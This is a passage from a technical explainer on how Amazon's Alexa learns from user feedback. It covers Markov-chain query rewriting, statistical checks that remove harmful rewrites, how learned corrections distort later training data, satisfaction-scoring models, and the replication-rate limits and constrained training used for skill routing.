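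The rewrite scores only 0.36, but it will work 90% of the time if it does as well for everyone as for the users who found it themselves. The rule can therefore reject useful corrections that few users discover. If "play maj and dragons" succeeded 30% of the time and only 30% of users went on to the right wording, the rewrite would score 0.27 and Alexa would leave the request unchanged, although rewriting it might triple the success rate.

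Calculating *N* for a million interpretations at once would be impractical, so the system solves a small separate chain for each starting request. It searches only about five steps ahead, because users reach success or failure by then for about 97% of interpretations. It then converts the chosen interpretation back into words, favouring the wordings that most often produced that interpretation in the logs.

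The method typically produces two kinds of bad rewrite. The first is too general. When a request fails and users try many different alternatives, the only request their attempts have in common may be a vague one, so "play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs". The second changes what the user asked for. "Play carter five by lil wayne" became "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because the newer album was unavailable for part of the logged period and listeners settled for the older one. Once Alexa has the new album, this rewrite causes a defective action on a request that would otherwise have worked.

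### Blocking rewrites that do worse than no rewrite

A separate check for such cases uses a model that scores individual exchanges to compare the defect rates of requests with and without the rewrite. A Z-test, a standard test for a difference between two rates, then gives a p-value. If the defect rate is higher with the rewrite and the p-value is below 0.01, the check removes the rewrite from the table.

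*Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021), an extended account of the same system, reports that this check ran every four hours, much more often than the daily job. In one example, the system shortened "play walk hard by dewey cox" to "play walk hard". The original had failed in 6 of 8 cases and the rewrite in 8 of 24. The test for harm gives a p-value of 0.98, so the rewrite stays because there is no evidence that it does harm. The paper also treats this as significant evidence that the rewrite helps, but the p-value for that claim is about 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold.

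A rewrite therefore remains in use until the evidence against it is strong. Suppose a rewrite doubles the defect rate from 20% to 40%. With 30 observations on each side (6 defects without the rewrite and 12 with it), the p-value is about 0.045 and the rewrite stays in use. With 60 on each side, the p-value is about 0.008 and the check blocks it. A rarely used rewrite may never collect enough observations to be blocked.

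To handle rare rewrites, the researchers added models that predict defect rates from features such as the domain, the intent and the names in the request. Alexa had used "play the a. b. c. song" as a rewrite only once, but it had about 3,000 observations of "play the song a. b. c.", which leads to the same song. The models could therefore predict the same rate for both.

These checks removed only a small share of the distinct bad rewrites. From a sample of 921 rewrites, the researchers estimated that 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad and that the checks caught 12.9% of those. Of the 152 removed rewrites they examined, 113 deserved removal. The share caught would be higher if each rewrite were weighted by how often Alexa used it, because evidence about common rewrites accumulates faster.

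The comparison also needs fresh data on requests that Alexa does not rewrite. If Alexa rewrites every request for the fifth Carter album as a request for the fourth, the logs cannot show that the original request has started to work. In later experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately left 2% of eligible requests unrewritten, which serves the same purpose as exploration in Microsoft's agent.

### The first live results

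In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the defect rate by more than 30% compared with leaving the same kinds of request unchanged. Three months after release, the researchers compared each distinct rewrite with no rewrite, using the same significance threshold of 0.01. Rewrites that did significantly better outnumbered those that did significantly worse by 11.8 to 1.

This win/loss ratio closely matched an estimate of 12.0 from 5,679 rewrites that people had labelled. Of those, 93.4% were accurate, compared with 55.2% for a neural network that the team had trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings. The Markov chain could use how often each correction occurred and recognise when a request already worked.

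The ratio counts each rewrite once, however many people it affects, and leaves out rewrites with no clear effect either way. In his 2022 keynote, *Why ambient computing needs self-learning*, Sarikaya gave a lower figure of 8.5 correct rewrites for every incorrect one. He did not explain the difference, and the two figures may not be comparable because he was counting correct rewrites rather than significant improvements.

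### How corrections distort the next round of learning

By 2022 Amazon's researchers had found that, once rewrites were live, the logs of users' behaviour that the system learned from also reflected its own corrections. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two simple ways to treat a rewrite in the log, both of which go wrong.

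The first option is to ignore the rewrite and record only what the user said and how the session ended. In the paper's example, speech recognition often produces "play theme" when users want "Team" by Lorde. The system learns the correction and users get their song. The log then shows "play theme" succeeding, so the system drops the correction as unnecessary. The error returns, users start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

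To illustrate this with the earlier figures, suppose that Alexa rewrites every "play maj and dragons", the rewrite works 90% of the time, traffic is steady, and the daily job gives equal weight to all 90 days of logs. After three weeks, the misheard request appears to succeed by itself 29% of the time, while the score for rewriting it has fallen to 0.28 because fewer logged users have had to rephrase. Alexa therefore drops the fix, and the request fails again until those three weeks of apparent success begin to leave the 90-day window, about ten weeks later. The system keeps no record that it has already solved the problem. Alexa's skill routing later used regression samples to keep such a record.

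The second way is to count every rewrite as though the user had said it. This preserves good fixes but also entrenches bad ones. Suppose "play la da dee" works well, but Alexa starts rewriting it as "play lady". The log now shows everyone who asks for "La Da Dee" moving on to "Lady", and nobody succeeding with the original request, because Alexa never carries it out.

The bad rewrite can even look successful. Suppose 1,000 users want "Lady" and 90% of them are satisfied, while 100 want "La Da Dee" and 10% of them are satisfied. The overall success rate for "play lady" is then 83%. The original request appears to have a success rate of 0%, so the system keeps the rewrite. Unless the separate check catches the error, users who want "La Da Dee" have to find a wording that the system doesn't rewrite, such as "play la da dee by cody simpson".

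### Weighing each rewrite by the evidence for it

The researchers' fix falls between these two treatments, counting a rewrite as a step in the chain to the extent that the evidence shows it helps.

For each rewrite, the system compares the outcomes of the original request when Alexa rewrote it and when Alexa left it alone. It represents each success rate as a range of plausible values, a Beta distribution, and calculates the probability that the rewritten version has the higher rate:

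$$\alpha = P(p_{\text{rewritten}} > p_{\text{unrewritten}})$$

Suppose 5 of 10 rewritten requests succeeded and 6 of 10 unchanged ones did. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, α is about one third. The rewrite looks slightly worse, but 20 requests are too few to be sure.

When a user makes another request after a rewrite, the system records three weighted links. The link from the original request to the rewrite has weight α. The link from the rewrite to the user's next request has weight β = α^ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the wording and sound are. The third link goes directly from the original request to the next one and has weight 1 − αβ.

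When a rewrite almost certainly helps, α is close to 1, and the log keeps the rewrite as a separate step, so the misheard request does not get credit for the rewrite's success. When a rewrite is harmful (α = 0.1) and the next request is similar (ρ = 0.8), β is about 0.16 and the direct link has a weight of about 0.98, so the system learns almost entirely from what the user said before and after the bad rewrite. Similarity matters because a user who immediately says nearly the same thing again probably did not get what they wanted.

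The system calculates α from the individual customer's history when there is enough data. Otherwise it uses all customers' history, and if that is also insufficient, it bases α on the kind of change, such as adding an artist's name. By the published formula, five observations each of the original and the rewrite are always enough, so α can rest on weak evidence.

In tests on labelled requests, the new model was much better than the old one at recognising which requests needed rewriting. Recall, the share of such requests that it found, rose by 0.47, and precision, the share of its choices that were right, rose by 0.18. When the researchers repeatedly retrained both models on fresh feedback, the new one improved and the old one became less accurate, which is direct evidence that the old system got worse as it learned from its own corrections. The repair increased the computing needed for training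 by only about 8%.

### The test in six languages

Amazon then ran an A/B test for nearly six weeks in 11 locales, or combinations of language and region. Compared with the baseline, the new system reduced defects in all six languages:

| Language | Relative reduction in defects |
|---|---|
| German | 22.73% |
| Italian | 23.98% |
| English | 25.78% |
| Portuguese | 26.21% |
| Spanish | 28.06% |
| French | 31.22% |

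In German, for example, the old system rewrote a misheard request for a Lil Nas X song as "lil nas you", while the new one produced the right name.

The test does not isolate the effect of the repair, because the new system also condensed conversations of several turns into one complete request. For example, if Alexa had to ask which playlist a song should go on, the system added the user's answer to the original request before building the chain. In the labelled tests, this change also helped the old model.

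These percentages describe only part of Alexa's traffic. Liu and colleagues later measured several rewriting methods combined over six weeks and found that Alexa rewrote 5.2% to 5.3% of requests. Those requests had about 18% fewer defects than similar ones that were deliberately left unrewritten.

### Dependence on the scoring model

All these results depend on software that estimates whether a user was satisfied. The 2022 system used an interaction quality model from *RoBERTaIQ* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which was trained on about 500,000 conversations labelled by people. Like the interpreter Liu and colleagues describe, the model uses the turns before and after a request and the time between them.

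The time between requests can change whether the first answer counts as defective. Suppose a user asks for "Hello" and gets the Pop Smoke song. If they ask for Adele's "Hello" six seconds later, the first answer was defective, but if they ask a minute later, they probably wanted to hear both. Without the timing information, the model's F1 score fell from 83.5% to 74.7%. Later turns can also reveal an error that isn't apparent from the reply. Alexa's answer to a question about "amungus plushies" looks reasonable until the user asks again about "among us plushies", toys based on a video game.

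On the test set, 84% of the exchanges the model marked as defective really were, and it found 82.9% of all defects. If 250 of 1,000 exchanges are defective, it finds about 207, misses 43 and wrongly flags about 40.

Random mistakes of this kind affect rewritten and untouched requests alike, so they tend to make a real improvement look smaller. Mistakes that depend on the rewrite are more serious. If a rewrite leads users to an acceptable substitute and they let it play, the model may record satisfaction even though they never got what they asked for. That raises α and, with it, the system's confidence in the rewrite. Ponnusamy and colleagues also used the model to help label the data on which they tested their repair, so the same mistake could affect both training and evaluation. They acknowledge that the system inherits the model's limitations.

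The best outside check comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared the results of the later combination of methods with human annotators' judgments. About a seventh of the measured gain disappeared, so most of the benefit seems to be real, at least for the kinds of request that annotators can judge.

### When a popular rewrite turns bad

The researchers' main warning concerns a widely used rewrite that suddenly stops working. Because α compares accumulated totals, the system may need an equally large amount of negative feedback to outweigh the rewrite's long record of success. In the meantime, many customers get a bad answer.

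For example, suppose a rewrite has succeeded 90,000 times in 100,000 uses, while the original request succeeds half the time. If the rewrite now fails every time, it takes 80,000 failures to bring its overall success rate down to 50%. A rewrite with the same success rate over 1,000 uses would need only 800, so the rewrites that help the most people take the longest to remove when they break.

Ponnusamy and colleagues suggested giving recent evidence more weight but left this for future work. In the meantime, they relied on outside checks that updated more often than the Markov chain. For rare and highly personal requests, there is too little evidence to settle on one rewrite, and the system may follow the larger group's preference instead of the user's.

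Liu and colleagues describe a later guard that reacts between updates of the rewriting models. It uses Thompson sampling, the method behind Microsoft's recommendations, to choose between the original request, the proposed rewrites and a question to the user. This makes part of the rewriting system a bandit, since Alexa now tries options and learns from the results. They present it as a way to catch cases like "Play Fearless", where a new hit makes an old rewrite wrong overnight. But the published algorithm only adds each new success or failure to a running total. Unless Amazon also discounts old results, this guard would also be slow to drop a rewrite with 90,000 past successes.

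### Follow-up messages to chatbots

Rephrasing is harder to interpret in conversations with text chatbots. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative. But when the researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label every turn, it detected only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. They also found that simply promoting answers that drew positive feedback and suppressing those that drew negative feedback could make a model worse.

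*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that uses the content of the follow-up message without first reducing it to success or failure. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?", the chatbot replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method calculates how likely the model was to produce each word of its reply, then recalculates this with the complaint included in the model's input. Training discourages words that become less likely and reinforces those that become more likely. Like a rephrased request to Alexa, the complaint shows both that something went wrong and what should have happened, but this method changes the model itself instead of adding an entry to a table.

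## Alexa's skill routing: mixing a learning policy with a copy of the current one

Query rewriting changes the words of a request before Alexa interprets it, but the request can still fail if Alexa sends it to the wrong skill. Early users often named the skill by saying "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]", a pattern that All Things Distributed calls "familiar but unnatural". Once Amazon let people leave out the name, Alexa had to choose from thousands of skills.

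A self-learning router can fix some errors and introduce others, as two requests quoted by Kachuee and colleagues show. Alexa's older router sent "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to shopping, and their self-learning policy correctly moved it to question answering. The older router had correctly sent "what is the best song in the world" to question answering, but the new policy moved it to a skill for finding music. To limit such regressions, the researchers combined a model that learns to raise user satisfaction with one that copies existing behaviour. The second model handles enough requests to keep changes in routing within a set limit.

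### The baseline router

Amazon first routed requests with hand-written rules, which cope poorly with varied phrasing and many competing skills. A learned router handles phrasing better, but Li, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Model Robustness for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* that once the router is in service, skills may change which requests they accept.

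The baseline in the 2022 experiments resembled a method for relabeling failed requests from *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020). One model identifies failures that a different interpretation could plausibly have prevented. Another chooses a better interpretation from the list Alexa had already produced. It learned from more than 8 million pairs, each consisting of a failed request and a rephrasing that worked. Only about 3% of the final training examples contained a correction. The rest repeated what Alexa had done, so the retrained system gave the same output as before on more than 99% of requests.

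Annotators reviewed 2,000 requests that the old and retrained systems interpreted differently. The retrained system's interpretation was better in 367 cases, worse in 196 and about equally good in 1,412. For example, it correctly treated "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?" as a weather request, but it chose the wrong kind of media for "Play Wings of Fire", probably because similar requests usually referred to another kind.

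In a live test on about 20 intents, the defect rate among changed requests fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. The software that counted those defects had also labelled the training data, so the figure may overstate the improvement.

Relabelling works only when users rephrase their requests. The contextual bandit that Kachuee and colleagues used instead can also learn when nobody does.

### Turning a conversation into a reward

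Kachuee and colleagues did not publish the formula for their reward. They cite *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) for measuring satisfaction. That paper's model learned from about 891,000 annotated Alexa sessions. Annotators rated one response in each session from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as satisfied.

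To score an exchange, the model also uses up to two turns on either side, like the feedback interpreter Amazon later described. A language model converts each turn into a list of numbers, further layers summarise the surrounding turns, and a classifier predicts whether the user was satisfied. The full model can therefore score requests that neither a user nor an annotator has rated.

Ratings were plentiful for music and weather, but many skills from outside developers had fewer than ten examples. So the researchers first trained the model on unlabelled sessions, which were about twice as numerous as the labelled ones. They shuffled requests or responses between sessions, so that "Play" might get the reply "The time is 12:55 pm", and trained the model to tell real sessions from shuffled ones. Then they trained it on the ratings.

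This preparation helped most when ratings were scarce. In one session, a user asked whether it was raining in New York, Alexa replied that no rain was expected tomorrow, and the user asked again. After training on only 1,024 ratings, the prepared model classified the first answer as defective, while a model without the preparation did not. On skills absent from the rated training data, the prepared model kept its advantage even when both models were trained on all the ratings.

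### What the score misses

A user can be satisfied without getting what they asked for. In another session from the same dataset, a user said "call liam", Alexa explained that it couldn't call that number, and the user thanked it. The label was "satisfied", which may fairly describe the user's mood even though Alexa didn't make the call.

Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* that asking users directly is more reliable than relying on annotators, but possible only occasionally. Alexa asked for feedback on 0.01% of eligible requests, covering 43 intents. It did not ask after an interruption because the question would have seemed unnatural, so the answers left out many of the most dissatisfied users. Combining users' answers with two prediction models identified about 60% of dissatisfied cases, compared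 with 47% for a model trained on annotations alone.

A reward for one request also doesn't measure whether the user comes back. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2023) studied about 14,000 people who used an assistant on their smartphones. Annotators judged one response per person, and the researchers adjusted for differences in device, request and earlier activity. An unhelpful response made users 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned after about 24 hours, when the effect was greatest. The effect faded within about a week.

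The researchers also followed 5,000 users over six months. In the first month, new users worded their requests more unusually than established users did, scoring 30% higher on a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording. The gap then closed, partly because some users adopted wording that worked and partly because others left. Those who left averaged 10.6 on this measure, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to an unusually worded request.

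Both kinds of change make an assistant look better without improving its answers. In Xiu and colleagues' illustration, 68% of surveyed active users are satisfied when the true figure for all users is 60%. The illustration assumes that dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. The largest effect the researchers measured was 3.2 points, and with that value their formula gives 60.8%. For an assistant that trains on its own logs, the loss of difficult requests may matter more than this small bias, because it leaves the next policy fewer examples of them to learn from.

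### Measuring how much a policy has changed

Because the reward can be wrong, Amazon also limited how far each update could move away from current behaviour. The replication rate measures this by comparing the probabilities that the two policies assign to the available actions:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\right|\right]$$

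The average runs over all requests in a group. Kachuee and colleagues grouped requests by intent, using the interpretation that language understanding ranked highest.

Suppose the old policy sends a request to shopping with probability 0.9 and to question answering with probability 0.1, and the new policy's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Each probability has changed by 0.2, so the differences add up to 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, so the replication rate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

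The formula measures the overlap between the two policies' sets of probabilities, which is 80% here and would be 100% for identical policies. If each policy made its own random draw, they would agree less often, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Even two copies of the old policy would agree only 82% of the time.

A rate of 80% could mean that every request has a somewhat different chance of reaching each skill, as in the example. It could also mean that 80% of requests are unaffected and the other 20% always go to a different skill. The rate alone doesn't show which of these is happening or whether the changes are improvements.

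### How the two models share requests

The two models receive the same information but have different training goals. The copy learns to give high probability to the logged action, regardless of its reward. The learner trains with IPS to maximise the estimated reward. The system then measures the learner's replication rate on separate data and calculates how often the copy must handle a request.

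Let κ be the learner's replication rate, τ the target, and *q* the copy's share of requests. If the copy is perfect, the combined rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)κ. Setting this equal to the target gives

$$q = \frac{\tau - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

If the learner already meets the target, *q* is zero. If the learner's replication rate is 95% and the target is 99%, the copy handles 0.04/0.05, or 80%, of requests. The learner handles the other 20% and changes 5% of those, so 1% of all requests change.

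| Learner's replication rate | Copy's share with a 99% target | Copy's share with a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 95% | 50% |

The system picks one of the two models at random for each request, so a user who repeats a request may get a different result. The system must also log the overall probability of the chosen action, weighted by how often each model is used. If the copy handles 80% of requests and gives an action a probability of 0.9, while the learner gives it 0.5, the system should log 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. Logging either model's own probability would distort the next IPS estimate, as overriding choices did in Microsoft's example.

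The mixture also slows corrections. Suppose the learner fixes 5% of an intent's requests and changes nothing else. With a 99% target, only a fifth of those requests benefit at first. If the copy then retrains on the new log, it learns the correction for that fifth, and the next update can reach two fifths. The correction reaches the whole group after five rounds.

Kachuee and colleagues suggested updating the learner more often than the copy, for example updating the learner daily and the copy weekly, so that the copy would adopt new behaviour gradually. A regression would also spread gradually, which would give engineers time to notice it.

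### What a 99% target allows

Suppose an intent receives one million requests and the new policy meets a 99% target. Up to 10,000 requests could still be routed differently, and all of them could belong to one use case, such as asking for a particular radio station.

The mixture may do nothing to prevent this. If the learner misroutes all 10,000 requests for that station and changes nothing else, its replication rate is exactly 99%. The copy's share is then zero, and every request for the station fails. If the station had 50,000 requests and the learner misrouted them all, the rate would be 95%. The copy would then handle 80% of the requests, and the other 10,000 would still fail. The method therefore slows the spread of a large regression but can let a small one through completely.

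The limit also applies to each update separately. After 52 weekly updates that each change 1% of behaviour, the replication rate compared with the original policy could be as low as 48%, even though every update met the target.

The calculation also assumes that the copy is accurate. If the copy matches the old policy on only 99.5% of requests and the learner matches it on 95%, a mix of 80% copy and 20% learner reaches 98.6%, below the target. Rare requests are harder to copy accurately. In *Data Augmentation for Improving Tail-traffic Robustness in Skill-routing for Dialogue Systems*, Wu, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) chose to study knowledge, shopping, video and books because the router in use at the time copied earlier decisions less accurately in those domains. They generated artificial requests with new wording and device information but the same interpretation and skill. Copying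 improved for 51 of the 63 intents with fewer than 10,000 examples. They also noted that the quality of satisfaction scores varies between groups of requests, so a rare intent can have both a poor copy and an unreliable reward.

Because even a perfect copy repeats the old policy's defective actions, Kachuee and colleagues reported replication separately for defective and sound actions. Suppose 100,000 of the million requests are defective and an update changes 10,000 requests:

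| Requests changed | Overall replication | Replication of defective actions | Replication of sound actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 defective ones | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| 10,000 sound ones | 99% | 100% | 98.9% |

The update in the top row can only help or replace one defect with another, while the update in the bottom row could break requests that already work. Both have the same overall rate. The separate figures depend on correct labels, however, because an undetected failure is counted as a sound action worth preserving.

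### The four-week test

Kachuee and colleagues ran an A/B test with about 6 million customers. The control group kept the baseline router, and the other group received four self-learning policies, one per week. The first policy trained on logs from the baseline, and the others on two-week windows of data from the self-learning group. The target for each intent was a replication rate of at least 90%.

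Because the team had limited opportunities for live tests, it updated only the learner. The copy imitated the original baseline throughout, so this test does not show how well gradually absorbing new behaviour works.

The self-learning policies earned more reward than the baseline, and their advantage generally grew from week to week. Each weekly live figure averaged about 40 million utterances. Before deployment, the team also estimated each policy's performance from the logs:

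| Policy | Estimated reward | Replication of baseline | Choices other than the policy's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.37% ± 0.02 | 98.06% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 93.41% ± 0.02 | 98.01% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 93.88% ± 0.02 | 97.75% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 93.75% ± 0.04 | 97.71% | 0.13% |

Overall replication stayed near 98%, far above the 90% minimum. The copy was not used for any intent where the learning policy already met that minimum, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would behave under a stricter target.

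With a replication rate of 97.71%, behaviour still changed on 2.29% of requests, or about 900,000 out of 40 million. Exploration fell by half, to 0.13%. At that rate, 40 million requests would include about 52,000 choices other than the policy's top choice, spread across many intents and skills. As the policy assigns more probability to its top choice, its logs contain less evidence about alternatives that might have become better.

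### Comparing the estimates with live results

The offline estimates and live rewards had a correlation of 0.89. The absolute values differed, so the estimates were more useful for ranking policies than for predicting their exact performance.

Only four policies went live in this test, and each supplies one pair of figures, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to almost 1. If the two figures were unrelated, four policies would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 11% of the time. Averaging each figure over millions of utterances makes it precise but does not add policies to the comparison.

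The estimates correctly predicted that the fourth policy would earn a lower live reward than the third. The system deployed it anyway because the expected drop was within the tolerance of the guard-rails, which experts had set in advance. Deployment continues automatically unless a policy fails a guard-rail, in which case deployment stops and a person investigates.

Some tolerance is reasonable, because estimates contain errors and a strict rule would also block harmless updates. But this decline of 0.13 percentage points was larger than the stated uncertainty of either estimate. Four declines of that size would cancel the estimated gain between the first and third policies, even if each passed by itself. Comparing new policies with an earlier, better one would reveal the accumulated loss. A stricter rule could also require a statistical bound on the new policy's performance before deployment.

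An earlier trial lasted 49 days and included seven updates of the learner and two of the copy. It showed steady, statistically significant improvement. This trial is the paper's only live evidence for a system that refreshes both models, but technical problems disrupted the update schedule, so it was not a clean test of regular retraining.

### What followed

Later in 2022, Kachuee and Lee criticised three aspects of the hybrid in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*. The learner trains without taking the replication target into account, so the copy may block much of what the learner has learned. The random mixture may be too coarse to protect small groups of requests. Engineers must also maintain a second model. Kachuee and Lee instead built the limits into the learner's training.

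Amazon's 2025 description of the router in Alexa+, which balances accuracy against speed, does not mention a copied policy or a replication target.

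## Alexa's skill routing: limits on change set for each domain

Routing mistakes do more harm in some domains than in others. A user who hears the wrong song can ask again, but a mistake in shopping may lose Amazon a sale. Kachuee and Lee therefore let engineers set a separate limit for each domain on how much routing could change, and trained a single policy to stay within those limits while learning to raise user satisfaction.

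### The settings

An engineer gives each domain a minimum and a maximum replication rate. Any difference from the current policy counts as a change, whether it comes from a random draw or from a firm new preference. Kachuee and Lee tested three sets of limits. The most detailed, called "explore", looks like this:

| Domain | Minimum replication | Maximum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99% | 100% |
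| Home automation | 99% | 100% |
| Notifications | 99% | 100% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 95% |
| Music | 90% | 97% |
| All others | 98% | 100% |

When the maximum overlap between the new policy and the old one is below 100%, the new policy has to make some different choices. In the knowledge domain, it has to move at least 5% of its probability to them, which produces evidence about skills that the old policy rarely used.

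The other two sets have no such maximum. "Global" requires at least 99% replication in every domain. "Critical" requires at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications and 98% for everything else, so it is slightly looser than "global".

### The constrained objective

Training solves this problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_\theta(x,a,r)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_k^{\min} \le R_\theta(x) \le c_k^{\max}$$

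Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network. Each logged request has a situation *x*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and a domain *k*, and 𝔼 is the average over the log. The limits for domain *k* are *c*ₖᵐⁱⁿ and *c*ₖᵐᵃˣ, and *R* is the replication rate on a single request. The loss *L* is the reward weighted by inverse propensity scoring (IPS), with a minus sign so that a lower loss means a higher estimated reward:

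$$L_\theta(x,a,r) = -\,r\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

In this formula, π₀ is the current policy and π_θ the new one.

Ordinary neural-network training has no direct way to enforce such limits, so Kachuee and Lee turned them into penalties:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_\theta + e^{u_k}\max(0,\, c_k^{\min} - R_\theta) + e^{v_k}\max(0,\, R_\theta - c_k^{\max})\right]$$

The number *u*ₖ controls the penalty for changing too much in domain *k*, and *v*ₖ controls the penalty for changing too little. The exponentials keep both penalty weights positive. If a shopping request's replication rate is 97%, it is 0.02 below its 99% minimum, so a weight of 10 adds 0.2 to the loss. A request within its limits adds no penalty.

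These limits are soft, unlike the binding rules in Microsoft's support agent. Training can break a limit if the estimated gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

### Limits on each request

Kachuee and Lee describe the limits as rates for a whole domain, but their formula applies them to each request separately. Suppose a new policy completely reroutes one shopping request in 100 and leaves the other 99 alone. The average replication rate is 99%, so the hybrid policy would allow this change. Under the penalty, however, the rerouted request falls 0.99 short of its minimum, and the unchanged requests do not offset that shortfall.

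*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, a 2024 paper on language models, shows why this matters. It compared two ways of training a model to avoid unsafe answers. One set a limit on average safety, so very safe answers could make up for unsafe ones, and the other penalized each unsafe answer. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe with the first method, compared with only a few with the second.

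Limits on each request also slow repairs. Suppose the old policy sends a certain shopping request to the wrong skill 99% of the time and to the right one 1%. If every update meets the 99% minimum, the right skill's share rises by at most one percentage point per update. Reaching 50% then takes at least 49 updates, which is most of a year if updates are weekly.

### Why the weights are hard to choose

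The penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking a limit, and that gain varies greatly between records. If training moves a small amount of probability δ onto a logged action, the IPS estimate for that record rises by *r*δ/π₀. Once the request is below its minimum, the penalty rises by δ times the weight.

If the old policy chose a successful action with probability 0.5, any penalty weight above 2 stops further change from improving the training objective, but if that probability was 0.01, the weight must exceed 100. A few lucky successes can move the policy far from its current behaviour if the weight is too small, while too large a weight makes the penalty outweigh the reward during training, so the policy learns little.

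### A fixed weight

The simplest of the three methods uses one constant weight for all domains. Kachuee and Lee call it "quadratic", after a standard penalty that squares each violation. They tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and kept 10 for the global limits and 1,000 for the other two sets. Since 1,000 was the largest weight they tried, a larger one might have worked better for those two sets.

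Because violations are squared, small ones add little to the loss. Missing a minimum by 0.01 gives a squared violation of 0.0001, which adds only 0.1 to the loss even with a weight of 1,000. A single constant also gives every domain the same weight, though some need a stronger penalty than others.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) still uses a fixed weight to train language models, because tuning a weight for individual prompts is tedious. The penalty applies only when the average safety cost exceeds a threshold, so it limits the average rather than the cost of each answer.

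### The minimax game

The minimax method treats training as a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to reduce the penalised loss, and the other raises the penalty weights to increase it. The method comes from *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (2019), by Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, who used it to teach language models rules such as that a word naming an organisation cannot be a verb.

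At each step, the training program calculates the penalised loss on a batch of logged requests. It then raises *u* and *v* in proportion to how strongly each affects the loss, and adjusts the policy. The setting η controls how fast *u* and *v* grow, and γ controls how quickly η shrinks. Two other settings control how often the weights change, but Kachuee and Lee found that tuning them made little difference.

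The weights can never fall, because a violation is either zero or positive. They also grow faster as they get larger. If the average violation stays at *h* and the weight starts at 1, then after *t* steps without any shrinking of η, the weight is roughly

$$w(t) \approx \frac{1}{1 - \eta h t}$$

For example, with *h* = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the weight is 2 after 500 steps and 10 after 900, and it grows without bound near 1,000. With η = 0.01, it is only 1.1 after 1,000 steps. With η = 1, it grows without bound near 100. A tenfold change in η can therefore turn almost no penalty into an overwhelming one.

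In real training, violations shrink as the penalty weight grows, so the weight takes longer to explode. But some violations cannot disappear. If only one skill can handle music requests, the replication rate is always 100%, above the 97% maximum, so the penalty weight for music keeps growing.

Kachuee and Lee plotted the weights over the first 3,000 steps, on a scale that runs up to 10¹¹. The minimax weight rose throughout, and they believe this explains why the method is so sensitive to its settings.

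Nandwani and colleagues proved that their version converges as training continues indefinitely, but only if the weights change more and more slowly relative to the policy. For two of the three sets of limits, the best settings Kachuee and Lee found did not slow the weight changes at all.

Later researchers have run into similar problems. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering to reduce the training swings that such weights cause, and tests it in simulations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognised even with a single weight. The instability gets worse when a neural network assigns a weight to every situation, because the network may penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones or lose penalties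 that are still needed. Replacing Alexa's domain limits with much finer ones could therefore make training less stable.

### The meta-gradient method

Kachuee and Lee's own method adjusts the weights according to their effect on data that the policy has not just trained on. Each step works as follows:

1. The program makes a temporary copy of the policy and trains it for one step on a batch of requests, using the current penalty weights.
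2. It measures how badly the copy violates the limits on a second batch.
3. It calculates how slightly different weights would have changed that result, and adjusts them to reduce violations.
4. It discards the copy and trains the real policy on the first batch with the new weights.

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, had already used a related method for simulated robots. They adjusted how fast the penalty weight changed, whereas Kachuee and Lee adjust the weight itself. Calian and colleagues wanted a sensible compromise when engineers set a limit that the system cannot meet. Their example is a product manager who wants to improve one measure without letting another drop by "approximately X%", where X is often inaccurate.

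The measure on the second batch, called the meta-objective, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\lambda)\,L_\theta + \lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\, c_k^{\min} - R_\theta) + \max(0,\, R_\theta - c_k^{\max})}{p(k)}\right]$$

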